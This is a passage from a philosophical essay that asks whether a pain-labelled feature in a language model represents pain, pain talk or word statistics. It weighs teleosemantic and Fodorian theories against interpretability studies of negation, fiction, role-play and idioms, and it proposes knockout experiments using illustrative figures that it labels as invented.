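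The disjunction problem therefore returns as indeterminacy of function. Selection explains why R is there but doesn't settle which of several coinciding properties R's function is to detect. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the objection to Fodor (1990), cites more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to answer it, and still counts it among the most important unanswered objections to theories of this type.

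A pain feature has a similar set of candidates:

| Content of the frog's state | The pellet | Corresponding content of the feature | "Patient denies pain." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Certain wording | Correct |
| Fly | Error | Somebody in pain | Error |
| Frog food | Error | Text in which pain vocabulary helps prediction | Correct |

Cases that fit one candidate content but not another are more common for the pain feature than for the frog. Frogs evolved in ponds without pellets, but the model's training text included novels and medical notes from the start. Training could therefore have shaped the feature through its effects on the model's predictions of those texts too.

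### Whether training is a kind of selection

All this applies to language models only if training can give their parts functions. During training, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is

L = −ln p

so a confident correct prediction has a low loss. Each weight w then changes by a small step:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how the loss would change if w increased slightly, and η sets the step size. Suppose w connects the word "pain" to a feature. The update strengthens this connection if a stronger one would have made the actual next words in a batch of text more probable on balance. After many updates, the connection has its present strength because of its effect on prediction.

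Natural selection needs a population that varies, and the variants that do badly leave fewer offspring. Ordinary training instead adjusts a single network, with no reproduction or death, and uses calculus to work out in advance which small change would help.

But teleosemantic theories also allow for processes other than natural selection. Papineau has appealed to learning and Dretske to conditioning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Justin Garson argues that keeping some items and losing others can count as selection even if nothing is copied. Gradient training resembles these processes quite closely, because it strengthens connections that reduce errors and weakens those that add to them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) also concludes that training meets the selection requirement. A philosopher who thinks that conditioning gives a rat's brain state a function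 has little reason to deny that training gives a connection one.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) sets a stricter condition for the kind of representation that major theories of mind try to explain. A mismatch must be a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. Training nearly meets this condition, since a bad prediction changes the weights, but a finished model's weights stay the same after a mistake. A historical theory can accept this, since it counts a stopped heart as failing even though the heart doesn't register the failure.

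Training the language model shaped the weights that write a direction into the residual stream and the weights that later read it. Researchers trained the sparse autoencoder afterwards, so a feature in its dictionary has a function in prediction only to the extent that it matches a direction the model writes and reads. A feature that merges pain and hospitals may not match any such direction.

On the teleosemantic view, content depends on history, so two networks with identical weights could differ in content. The standard test case is Swampman, an imaginary creature that forms by chance as an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls Swampman the "scariest threat" to standard teleosemantics, which has to deny that the creature has thoughts about anything. By the same reasoning, if a network's random starting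 weights happened to match those of a trained model, its features would fire on the same sentences but represent nothing. An ordinary copy of a trained model keeps its content because its weights come from the original. On Fodor's account, by contrast, content depends only on present dispositions.

### Pains or statistics about words

Even if training is selection, it rewarded the model for predicting tokens. It may therefore have given features functions that concern only words.

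*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), takes roughly this position. It argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting the selection-history requirement, and that earlier work has not examined this difficulty enough. It concludes that the features of a model trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together). Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, redirects these features toward what people believe, as expressed in text and in annotations of the model's output.

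On this view, a pain-labelled feature in a pure text predictor would mean something like *words such as "ache" and "wince" are likely here*. It could still be wrong if it fired on a request for bread, but firing on the knight or the medical chart would be correct. After fine-tuning, its content might be closer to *people believe that someone is in pain*. Firing on the knight would then be an error, since readers know he is invented, but firing on an email from someone faking a bad back would be correct if people believed it.

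Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reach a more favourable conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), which sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of doing so. In an earlier version (2023), they argue that the information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. Training text carries traces of pain in the same way, through people who have felt it.

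The teleosemantic answer relies mainly on fine-tuning to establish a feature's function. Developers fine-tune chatbots partly for factual accuracy, which depends on how the world is. If a feature survives fine-tuning because it helps the model produce correct answers about which drugs relieve a migraine, its usefulness has depended on facts about migraines.

In a summary for the *Brains Blog*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, especially in domains with strict rules. For example, Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. The researchers could then read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The position determines which moves are legal, so tracking the board helps predict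 the next move. Pain is much more loosely connected to text. People hurt without writing about it, exaggerate it in emails and invent it in novels, so the argument from prediction alone is weaker for a pain feature than for a square on an Othello board.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that teleosemantics earned its credibility on animals without language, which selection shaped for tasks such as feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and their connection to the world comes from human raters. The uranium example answers only part of this objection by showing that information can come second-hand. The objection is about what decides success, which depends on how the raters judge answers. Fine-tuning favours features that help the model get the facts right if raters check answers against evidence, but if they go by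 what sounds plausible, it favours features that help the model sound right.

### What each kind of firing contributes

If prediction is all that matters, a feature's function consists of the contributions to prediction that led training to keep it. The invented sample of 1,000 firings illustrates this.

Let the benefit of a firing be how much the loss rises when researchers knock the feature out. If the actual next word has a probability of 0.221 with the feature and 0.200 without it, the benefit is ln(0.221 / 0.200), or about 0.10. A negative benefit means the model predicts better without the feature. The benefits below are invented, like the counts.

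| Kind of text | Firings | Average benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal pain | 400 | 0.10 | 40.0 |
| Fiction | 250 | 0.10 | 25.0 |
| Medical text | 130 | 0.08 | 10.4 |
| Idiom or metaphor | 150 | 0.03 | 4.5 |
| Sarcasm | 50 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| Stray | 20 | −0.20 | −4.0 |
| All firings | 1,000 | 0.075 | 75.4 |

On this reading, firing on idioms is part of the feature's function, as is firing on fiction and medical text. Only the sarcastic and stray firings are errors, which makes 70 errors in 1,000 firings, compared with 600 if the content were *literal pain*. The content of the eagle call excludes clouds because looking up at a cloud never helped a monkey. By the same principle, the content of the feature includes idioms, because firing on "a pain in the" helps to predict "neck".

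This method also excludes bread more firmly than a method based on fit. Collecting ten times as much text would multiply every total by ten without making a negative total positive.

A single firing can improve a prediction by luck. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing it has dried up, and finds a pool halfway there. The monkey gets its water, but its belief about the stream was false and did not perform its function. Similarly, suppose the feature fires on a complaint about a brother and makes "relief" more likely, and the next sentence happens to be "What a relief when he left." That one success would not make the firing correct. Firing on the idioms is part of the feature's function only if it regularly improves predictions there.

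Whether the idiom firings count as errors depends on a small difference in their average benefit. If that average were −0.03, they would be errors, but the feature's overall benefit would still be 66.4 and training would presumably still keep it. The result also depends on how one groups the texts. Suppose that 100 of the 150 idiom firings are on "a pain in the", with an average benefit of 0.06, and the other 50 are on "my brother is a pain", with an average of −0.03. The total is still 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, but a third of the idiom firings are now errors. A finer division could always produce more errors, down to counting each unhelpful firing as its own kind, so the theory can't determine what the function includes without a principled way to sort texts. The right groups may not be ones that people would choose. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may not match human concepts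 at all, given how unusual its training is.

### Why present benefit is only a proxy

A knockout measures what a feature does in the finished model on text the researcher chose, but the feature's function depends on what it did on the training text during training. Idioms might have greatly strengthened the feature early in training, before a separate feature began to handle them. A knockout would then show that the feature now has almost no benefit on idioms, even though idioms help explain why it exists.

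The same problem arises in biology with penguin flippers, which evolved from forelimbs selected for flight but are no longer for flying. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. For a model, this view would give the last stages of training more weight than the first, and fine-tuning might change a feature's function.

Training also followed the effects of small changes in the feature's strength, and never compared the model with and without the feature. Once training has settled, making the feature slightly stronger should help on some texts as much as it hurts on others. Removing the feature altogether could still raise the loss by 75.4.

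One could instead define a feature's function by its present benefit rather than its history. Bence Nanay defends such a theory for organisms, on which a part's function is whatever it does that *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Hundertmark presents a dilemma for these theories. If function depends on the organism's actual circumstances, content disappears too easily, since a blindfold could deprive a visual state of its content. If it depends only on standard circumstances, something has to determine which ones are standard, and the best candidate is the history the theory was meant to avoid. The same difficulty arises for a language model that a French bakery uses to take orders. Its pain feature might do nothing but harm in that job, yet it would be strange if deploying the model there had changed what the feature represents.

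Developers of some open models, such as Pythia, have released copies saved at many points during training. This gives researchers an advantage over biologists, who can't test the frogs of ten million years ago. Measuring a feature's benefit in each copy, on a sample of the original training text, would give much better evidence of its selection history than a single knockout at the end of training.

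### Medical text

Medical text is the hardest case for the claim that the feature means *somebody is in pain*. A chart might record that a patient "denies chest pain, shortness of breath or palpitations". A leaflet lists headache, nausea and joint pain as side effects. A textbook defines neuralgia as pain along the course of a nerve. None of these passages states that anyone is in pain, but in each a pain feature could help predict the next words, because doctors ask about chest pain and breathlessness together, and leaflets list one symptom after another.

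How much the feature helps prediction depends on how later layers use it. If they used the feature as evidence that the patient was in pain, they would make "severe" and "morphine" more likely, and predictions after "denies pain" would get worse. A benefit of 0.08 would make sense if they used the feature to favour symptom vocabulary, or if they combined it with a separate signal from the word "denies". In the second case, the feature might represent pain while another part of the network represented the denial. Nobody appears to have measured the benefit of a pain-labelled feature on medical text.

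Either way, the pain feature is useful when it fires on the chart, even though there is no pain, whereas a false alarm such as an eagle call with no eagle is useless to a monkey. On a consumer theory, the feature's content is the condition under which the later layers succeed in their task. If that task is to choose suitable vocabulary, the condition that covers the knee, the knight and the chart is that the text is about pain. The content under teleosemantics is then *pain talk*, one of the broad contents, and training history gives a reason to exclude bread from it.

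### Getting back to a narrower content

A defender of *pain* can reply that we should look for the cause that best explains the benefit. Writers make fictional knights groan because real wounded people groan. Leaflets mention pain next to swelling because injuries and diseases produce both. If real pain explains the patterns in all these texts, it also explains why a feature that picks up those patterns is useful, even in texts where nobody is in pain. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly argues that when a system's internal structure mirrors some part of the world, the match gives the system content only if its use of the match explains its success at the task.

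This explanation could go further back than pain, to torn ligaments and inflamed nerves, so the defender has to say why it should stop at pain. A more serious difficulty is that a model can presumably have a feature that helps it predict text about dragons, which don't exist. How people write about dragons is enough to explain why that feature is useful, so it isn't clear why the explanation for a pain feature has to go beyond how people write about pain.

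Another reply is that the function depends on normal conditions, which for a pain feature are sincere reports. Millikan defines normal conditions as those that help explain how a mechanism performed its function in the past, not as those that are common. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* reject the statistical reading because too many different conditions are statistically normal. A red face, for example, can normally be a sign of sunburn, exertion or overheating. Millikan's definition picks out the right conditions for sperm, because only those that reached an egg explain why there are more sperm. But the pain feature succeeded on fiction and medical text too. To call only the sincere reports normal, one would already have to know that the feature's function concerned real pain.

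The defender has a better argument when the feature's consumer has a more demanding job. A later component that chooses vocabulary needs only a signal of pain talk, but one that decides whether to recommend a doctor needs a signal of whether the user is hurt. Suppose that raters mark an assistant down when it answers "My brother is a pain in the neck" by asking how long the neck has been sore. Fine-tuning would then favour a feature that doesn't fire on idioms, or later layers that disregard it when it does. For the component that gives the advice, a firing on this sentence would be an error, even if it still helped another component to predict "neck". The same feature could have different contents for different consumers, and measuring how later layers use its firings would show which consumers it has.

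*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) would derive demanding tasks from how people use a system rather than from its training. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does to contribute to that use, even if nobody knows the component exists. The paper compares this to Roman concrete, which withstands seawater because of minerals its makers knew nothing about. Firing on the brother could then be a malfunction in a chatbot that sorts hospital patients by urgency but harmless in a tool for writing novels, even if the two had identical weights. But these functions depend on what people intend, so a feature would have content the way a fuel gauge does, and the theory could not explain how content arises in the first place.

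Raters who see only text would reward the same sympathetic answer whether a user had a backache or was convincingly faking one, so *the user says that it hurts* explains the reward as well as *the user is hurting*. Feedback from the world could distinguish these contents. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer robot models whose training favours internal states that help them act to bring about particular results. Suppose developers similarly trained a medical assistant on whether its patients' pain went away. The feature would fire on both a faked email and an honest one with the same wording, but only the honest cases would have contributed to the assistant's success. Firing on the fake would then be an error, even though nothing in the text revealed the deception.

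## The view that pain is represented but not asserted

Someone who reads in a novel that pain tore through a knight's arm thinks of pain without believing that anyone is hurt, and so makes no mistake, whereas a faked email about a bad back can deceive its reader. The novel reader's thought is still about pain in the ordinary, narrow sense, since they expect the knight to drop his sword because real pain makes people drop things.

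If a pain feature works the same way, it represents pain, but nothing in the network asserts that anyone is in pain. In that case, its firing on the novel is not an error and gives us no reason to broaden the feature's content.

### Content and commitment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts what someone desires or hopes as content, along with what they assert or believe. Different mental states can therefore have the same content. A nurse can believe that a patient is in pain, fear it, wonder about it or suppose it during a training exercise. If the patient is not in pain, only the belief is false. Unlike the other states, the belief involves commitment, which is the use of a representation to claim that something is so.

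A short argument suggests that a thought can keep its content whether or not anyone asserts it: "If the patient is in pain, she needs morphine. The patient is in pain. So she needs morphine." The first sentence doesn't claim that she is in pain, but the conclusion follows only if "the patient is in pain" has the same content there as in the second sentence. The philosopher Peter Geach used arguments of this form to show this, and credited the point to Gottlob Frege.

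*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) applies a similar distinction to neural networks. Concepts, such as *pain*, combine into propositions, such as *the patient is in pain*, and only propositions can be true or false. A system can believe a proposition, have it as a goal or merely suppose it. In Chalmers's example, a model in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He thinks sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than propositions, because no dictionary could have an entry for every proposition. If so, a pain-labelled feature firing would show that the concept *pain* is active, but not whose pain it is or whether anyone is really in pain.

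Commitment in this sense doesn't require a mind. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. If the room is actually at 65, the reading is wrong but the goal is only unmet, because the two states play different roles in the device.

*Robustness without asymmetry* (Manfredi and Summerfield, 1992) reports that Fodor also thought the disjunction problem covers more than error. A saddle can make someone think of a horse without making them judge that one is there, and a theory that handled only mistakes would not explain such thoughts.

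This observation doesn't explain why the thought is about horses. Fodor used asymmetric dependence to explain that. Someone who thinks that the feature represents pain without asserting it also needs a theory, such as asymmetric dependence or selection by training, to explain why the content is *pain* and not *pain talk*. But their view removes one reason to prefer *pain talk*, which had seemed to be the only way to avoid counting 600 of the 1,000 invented firings as mistakes.

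### Fiction, sarcasm, denial and idiom

In the story, the knight is in pain, so the feature's firing fits the story. It wouldn't fit if the knight's armour were enchanted and he felt nothing, so a reader can be wrong about fictional pain too. If the knight only pretends to be wounded, to lure an enemy closer, a reader who misses this pretence within the fiction will misunderstand the plot.

Unlike fiction, sarcasm concerns the actual world. A traveller who says "Oh, the agony" about a free upgrade does not mean it literally, but a listener has to think of agony to get the joke, and then conclude that the traveller is pleased. Conversely, someone who says "A second root canal. Lovely." uses no pain words but is probably in pain.

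Negation fits the view for a slightly different reason. A doctor who says "The patient is not in pain" is making a full assertion, not pretending or supposing anything. Frege argued that "not" belongs to the content and is not a way of withholding commitment, since it can appear in a clause that nobody asserts, as in "If she isn't in pain, she can go home." On this account, pain is part of a larger content, *no pain*, which the doctor asserts. Understanding the sentence still involves thinking of pain, so the feature's firing isn't an error. The chart entry "Patient denies pain" adds a further step, because it records what the patient said and doesn't quite claim that the patient was right.

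The view helps least with worn idioms. Someone who calls a brother a pain in the neck is not reporting pain, inventing it, joking about it or denying it. A fresh metaphor, such as calling a spreadsheet a migraine, still uses the thought of pain as a comparison, so the feature's firing need not be an error. For "my brother is a pain", we must still decide whether the firing is an error or the feature also represents a second sense of the word.

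### What a network would have to keep track of

To fit this view, a language model would need to represent pain and also record its status, such as *fictional*, *ironic* or *denied*. The representation of pain should be much the same across these statuses, and the model should record a given status in much the same way for pain as for other things, such as hunger.

The record also has to belong to the right pain. Take the note "Patient denies chest pain but reports headache." Let c and h be directions for chest pain and headache, and d and r directions for *denied* and *reported*. If the network added everything into one vector, it would get

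c + h + d + r

which is also what it would get for a patient who reports chest pain and denies a headache. It can avoid the confusion by keeping c + d at the words "chest pain" and h + r at the word "headache". Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Later layers must then consult the record, because a label that nothing reads makes no difference to what the model does.

Language models can track what a character in a story believes. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied simple stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. Llama 3 70B numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. At each drink, it stores the numbers of the matching character and container. When the question comes, it uses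 those numbers to look back and find the right drink.

The researchers tested this by copying activations from one story into another. In the receiving story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. In the source story, the correct answer was tea, which came first. Copying the final token's activation from a layer beyond 56 changed the answer to tea. Copying it from any layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which was correct in neither story. So in those layers the activation held a pointer to the first drink, but not yet the drink itself.

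If a story adds that one character can watch the other, the network creates another marker for this and later uses it to update its representation of what the watcher believes. This marker is close to a record of status. However, the stories were very simple, and the researchers kept only those that the model answered correctly. A marker for *invented* or *denied* could work similarly, but finding one attached to pain would take a separate experiment.

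### How models process "not"

Researchers have studied negation inside language models in more detail than fiction or sarcasm. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It compared two ways a model might process the negated prompt. The model could activate representations of animals and suppress those of amphibians, or it could build a representation of *not an amphibian* that directly favours words like "mammal".

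In the model's early layers, attention components bring information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activation there whether the word was negated. Zhou and colleagues think it plausible that this activation is roughly the sum of a direction for "not" and a representation of the word. For "not in pain", the activation would then contain a pain representation with a direction for "not" added to it, as the view requires.

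In the middle layers, the components that pass information on to the end of the prompt promote words for the alternative, such as "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Such words were among the most promoted in more than 80% of examples, while words for the negated thing were among the most suppressed in just over 30%. By the end of the sentence, then, the model might represent "not in pain" as something like *comfortable*, with pain itself only weakly suppressed. Whether a pain feature fires would depend on where in the sentence one looked. This may be part of why painless injuries had intermediate scores on the pain direction, which Tagliabue and colleagues measured at the end.

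A model can also represent a negation that has too little influence on its output. The six models that Zhou and colleagues tested gave the right answer to 92 to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones, with failures like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet in at least 95% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction. Attention components in later layers overrode the effect of the negation by promoting words that usually go with the negated word. When the researchers prevented those components from drawing on earlier words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69%. So a model could register that a patient is not in pain and still continue the text as if she were.

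These results may not carry over to clinical notes. The prompts all used explicit words such as "not" and "cannot", whereas the negation in "denies" is part of the verb's meaning. *Pain* also lacks the obvious alternatives that *amphibian* has. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), which studies a much smaller model, gives another reason for caution. It traces sensitivity to negation to a small set of attention components. Removing them made GPT-2 less sensitive to negation on the study's own sentences, but moved the same score in the opposite direction on another test set.

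### How models process fiction and irony

The best evidence that fiction and fact share a representation comes from work on emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, 1,200 for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. The resulting directions came entirely from fiction, but they also responded to messages that users presented as being about their own lives. For example, the direction for sadness was elevated when a user wrote that their dog had died that morning.

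These directions tracked whichever emotion mattered at each point in the text, without keeping a lasting record of whose it was. The model could recover the owner by attending to earlier positions. It might similarly attend to the words "Chapter One" when it matters whether the grief is real. The study's method would not reveal this, because it averaged each direction over stories alone, with no factual text for comparison.

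Models have information about what is fictional. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures the probability a model gives to each answer when asked whether a named thing is real or fictional. The original model gave real things an average probability of 0.994 of being real, and well-known fictional ones 0.002. But a model could give these answers about famous names by recalling that a name belongs to a novel, so they don't show that it marks an unnamed knight's pain as fictional while reading about it.

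A more general candidate for a status record is a direction that separates true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) shows how such a direction could arise in a small artificial network. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so registering that the text so far is false helps to predict what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. A language model could plausibly learn something similar from novels, since a page with one invented detail may well contain others. But a record that a whole passage is unreliable would not be enough for this view, because a historical novel can describe a real plague and an invented headache on the same page.

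Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how a direction of this kind behaves under pretence. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both answers in turn, and found a direction that separated the factual answers from the others. After the model read a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, the direction still sorted answers to questions about the story's topic almost as it had before, as one would expect if the model processed the story without treating it as true.

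Role-play had a very different effect. In one scripted conversation, the assistant gradually takes on the role of a spiritual guide who explains the power of chakras and finally claims to be a god. By the end, the direction had reversed for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for general science. When the model read an argument in which two copies of a language model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth as the speaker changed. The direction therefore seems to represent what is true according to the current role. A model playing a wounded knight might represent the knight's pain with the same apparent commitment as it would in a sincere report.

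Research on how models internally encode sarcasm is hard to find. The closest work is another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of each real answer. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, as the instructions required. The direction reversed within a few exchanges, which suggests that it had partly tracked which answer the conversation called for. If it had recorded what is actually true, it would have stayed the same. The researchers then included opposite-day examples when fitting the direction, and used this more robust version in the story and role-play tests. Real sarcasm is harder because nobody announces it. The experiments also don't establish that the model uses the direction to produce its answers.

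### Insults in a book

The only published test of a pain direction on fiction is in the appendix to the study by Tagliabue and colleagues. They took their 420 conversations, in a version they had revised to suit any listener, and presented each one as lines between two characters in a book that the user was writing. They then measured the gap between conversations in which the speaker harms the person addressed (H) and those in which the speaker describes their own suffering (S), and divided it by the same gap without the book:

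ratio = (H − S with the book) / (H − S without it)

A ratio of 1 means that the book made no difference. The table gives the median over 25 models for several directions, along with two other changes to the conversations. (For the teapot, the comparison is with two speakers who have no stated identity.)

| Change to the conversations | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness | Random direction |
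|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in a user's book | 0.22 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| User and assistant swap roles | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| The listener is a talking teapot | 1.08 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The drop to 0.22 may not show that the models discount fictional pain, because the gap shrank even more along the other directions, including a random one, which has no particular content to discount. The gaps shrank partly because the book made all the conversations more alike, reducing their spread to between 0.50 and 0.58 of what it had been along every direction in the table. When the researchers rescaled the pain scores to allow for this, the average gap fell by about half, from 1.07 to 0.55 standard deviations. The random figure is a rough guide, since the random gap was less than half the size of the pain gap to begin with and its ratio is less stable.

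The book changed the model's role as well as whether the pain was real. In the ordinary conversations, the model is about to answer as the person who has just been insulted. In the book, one character insults another, and the model is neither of them. The drop may therefore come from the direction's possible tie to whoever speaks next, and not from the fiction. The gap didn't shrink when the model had to reply as an insulted teapot, which is as fictional as any character in a novel.

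Even a clean drop in the pain signal for fictional cases would not fit well with the view that models record separately whether the pain is real. If the models represented the pain fully and marked it as fictional somewhere else, activity along the pain direction should stay about the same and some other part of the activity should change. A weaker signal could mean that the models represent less pain, or that the signal's strength itself indicates how far the pain is real. In the second case, a single number would reflect both the content and the model's commitment to it, and a high threshold for firing might select mostly the sincere cases.

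A better test would place the sentence "Pain tore through my arm" after the title page of a memoir and after the title page of a novel. Researchers would look for a difference in the model's activations between the two passages that also appears when the sentence is about hunger or joy. They could then copy that difference from one passage to the other and ask the model whether anyone was really hurt.

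### Whether such a feature can be wrong

If a feature represents pain without asserting that pain is present, it seems unable to be wrong. Even firing on bread would count as representing pain without asserting it, so the view would not classify it as a mistake. This is a serious objection, because the proposal that a feature's content is simply a list of everything that makes it fire failed for the same reason.

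A defender can reply that error belongs to the combination of feature and status. The word "pain" isn't false on its own either, but it helps to determine whether the sentences that contain it are true. In the same way, the feature supplies the pain, the status says how the pain figures in the text, and the two together are right or wrong:

| Text | Status of the pain | The combination is wrong if |
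|---|---|---|
| "My knee has been throbbing since I fell this morning." | Reported as fact | the knee doesn't hurt |
| "Pain tore through the knight's arm as the blade went in." | True in the story | the knight felt nothing |
| "Oh, the agony." | Said but not meant | the traveller really was suffering |
| "Patient denies pain." | Denied by the patient | the patient said that it hurt |
| "Je voudrais du pain." | Wanted by the customer | the customer wanted bread |

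The last combination is wrong because the customer wanted bread, even though nobody asserted that there was any pain. Replacing *pain* with *bread* would correct it, so the error lies in the pain feature. If a model instead read the scene with the knight and gave the number for an ambulance, the correction would be to replace *reported as fact* with *true in the story*, so the error would not lie in the pain feature. By this test, "my brother is a pain" is like the bread case, because the speaker does assert something about the brother, and the representation is correct only if *nuisance* replaces *pain*.

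The reply works only if the statuses are real. Otherwise a defender could invent one for each awkward case, such as *brought to mind by the spelling* for the bread, and no combination would ever be wrong. A real status should apply to contents other than pain and change what the model does with them. *True in the story* could meet that standard, because it would also apply to the knight's hunger and would stop the model from calling an ambulance. The feature may also fire on the bread without any later layer combining it with anything. In that case there is no combination to be right or wrong, so the reply doesn't settle whether the firing is an error.

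## Whether the idiomatic firing depends on the literal firing

On Fodor's account, a pain feature that fires on "My brother is a pain in the neck" is in error if idioms activate it only because literal pain does. To test this, researchers can remove the components that make the feature fire on literal pain and see whether it still fires on the idiom.

### A knockout test

The experiment uses a feature, a threshold and two sets of sentences, one about literal pain and one with idioms. Researchers first record how often the feature fires on each set. They then search the earlier layers for the components that the feature needs in order to fire on the literal sentences, and disable them. After restoring these components, they repeat both steps for the idiomatic sentences.

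The knockout has to target a route into the feature. Tagliabue and colleagues removed the pain direction itself from 25 models, by altering every set of weights that could write along it, to see how the models' replies would change. That method can't show whether the idiomatic firing depends on the literal firing, because it stops the feature from firing at all.

Suppose the feature normally fires on 80% of the literal sentences and 60% of the idiomatic ones. The table gives four possible results, with invented numbers.

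| Relation between the routes | Literal route removed: literal firings | Literal route removed: idiomatic firings | Idiomatic route removed: literal firings | Idiomatic route removed: idiomatic firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms depend on literal pain | 5% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Independent | 5% | 55% | 79% | 5% |
| Mutually dependent | 5% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Competing | 5% | 72% | 88% | 5% |

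If idiomatic firing depends on literal firing, removing the literal route lowers idiomatic firing by 50 of its 60 percentage points, while removing the idiomatic route lowers literal firing by only 1 of its 80. Fodor could cite this asymmetric dependence to say that the feature means *pain* and misrepresents the brother. If the routes are independent, removing the literal route lowers idiomatic firing by only 5 points. Neither cause is then more basic, and the content looks like *pain or nuisance*.

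The two routes will nearly always overlap, at least in the components that register the word "pain". Knocking out those components as part of the literal route would make the idiomatic firings collapse too, even if the routes were separate after that point. A fairer test compares the smallest knockout that stops the feature firing on idioms but not on literal sentences with the smallest that does the reverse. Fodor's condition holds if the first knockout is smaller.

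The experiment should also include a control that knocks out the same number of components at random. If that also lowers the firing rate on idioms from 60% to 55%, the drop reflects general damage. The comparison should use average strengths rather than counts of firings, because the threshold can create a false asymmetry. Suppose the feature fires above 1 and typically reaches a strength of 5 on literal sentences and 2 on idioms. A knockout that takes 1.5 from both leaves literal sentences at 3.5, still above the threshold, and idioms at 0.5, below it. Counting firings would suggest that only the idioms needed the missing component, although both lost the same amount. Another way to avoid this is to choose literal sentences on which the feature is only about as active as it is on idioms.

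### Choosing the sentences

"My brother has a pain in the neck" and "My brother is a pain in the neck" differ by one word and are about the same person. Keeping the person the same matters because who is in pain affects the measurement. In three models, Ferrara built one pain direction from first-person sentences and another from third-person sentences, and their cosine similarity was only 0.63 to 0.73. Comparing "I have a pain in my neck" with "My brother is a pain in the neck" would mix the difference between first and third person with the difference between literal and idiomatic use.

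Some of the literal sentences should describe pain without naming it. Otherwise, the literal sentences may activate the feature only through the word "pain", which the idioms also contain. Emotion research offers a template for such sentences. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) builds on an earlier set of 96 short clinical vignettes that evoke an emotion through situations and behaviour, without emotion words, and it pairs each vignette with a neutral control.

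Researchers also have to decide where in the sentence to measure the feature. Its activation at "pain" can depend on the preceding "is a" or "has a", but not on "in the neck", which comes later. So if the feature fires only at "pain", disabling the components that recognise the complete idiom won't affect its firing, because they can't recognise the idiom until "neck".

### What studies of idioms have found

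No published study seems to have run this test on a pain feature. The closest evidence comes from research on how models process idioms in general.

Oh et al. (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, selected 245 idioms that people had rated as also making sense literally. They placed each in an unfinished sentence, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where "old" or "sick" fits the figurative reading and "angry" or "mad" fits the literal one. For each reading of each idiom, they chose twenty possible next words and added up the probabilities the model gave them. Most of the work used Llama 3.2 1B, and three other models behaved similarly.

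The researchers then took one component at a time and replaced its output at the idiom's words with its average over all the idiom sentences. Replacing the output of the attention components in layer 1 lowered the total for the figurative words by 0.30 and raised the total for the literal words by 0.16. The same replacement had little effect on plain paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so", so it wasn't simply damaging the model's general ability to process sentences. After layer 4, replacements at the idiom's words made almost no difference. Oh and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve the figurative reading and suppress the literal one.

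They also copied activity in the other direction, from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase about kicking a container. Copying the early components that seemed to handle idioms raised the figurative total by 0.17 and lowered the literal total by 0.29. Copying random components changed each total by less than 0.01.

After the early layers, the two readings take partly separate paths. The figurative reading passes mainly through the word after the idiom, "because", in the middle layers, while the literal reading goes more directly from the idiom's words to the final prediction.

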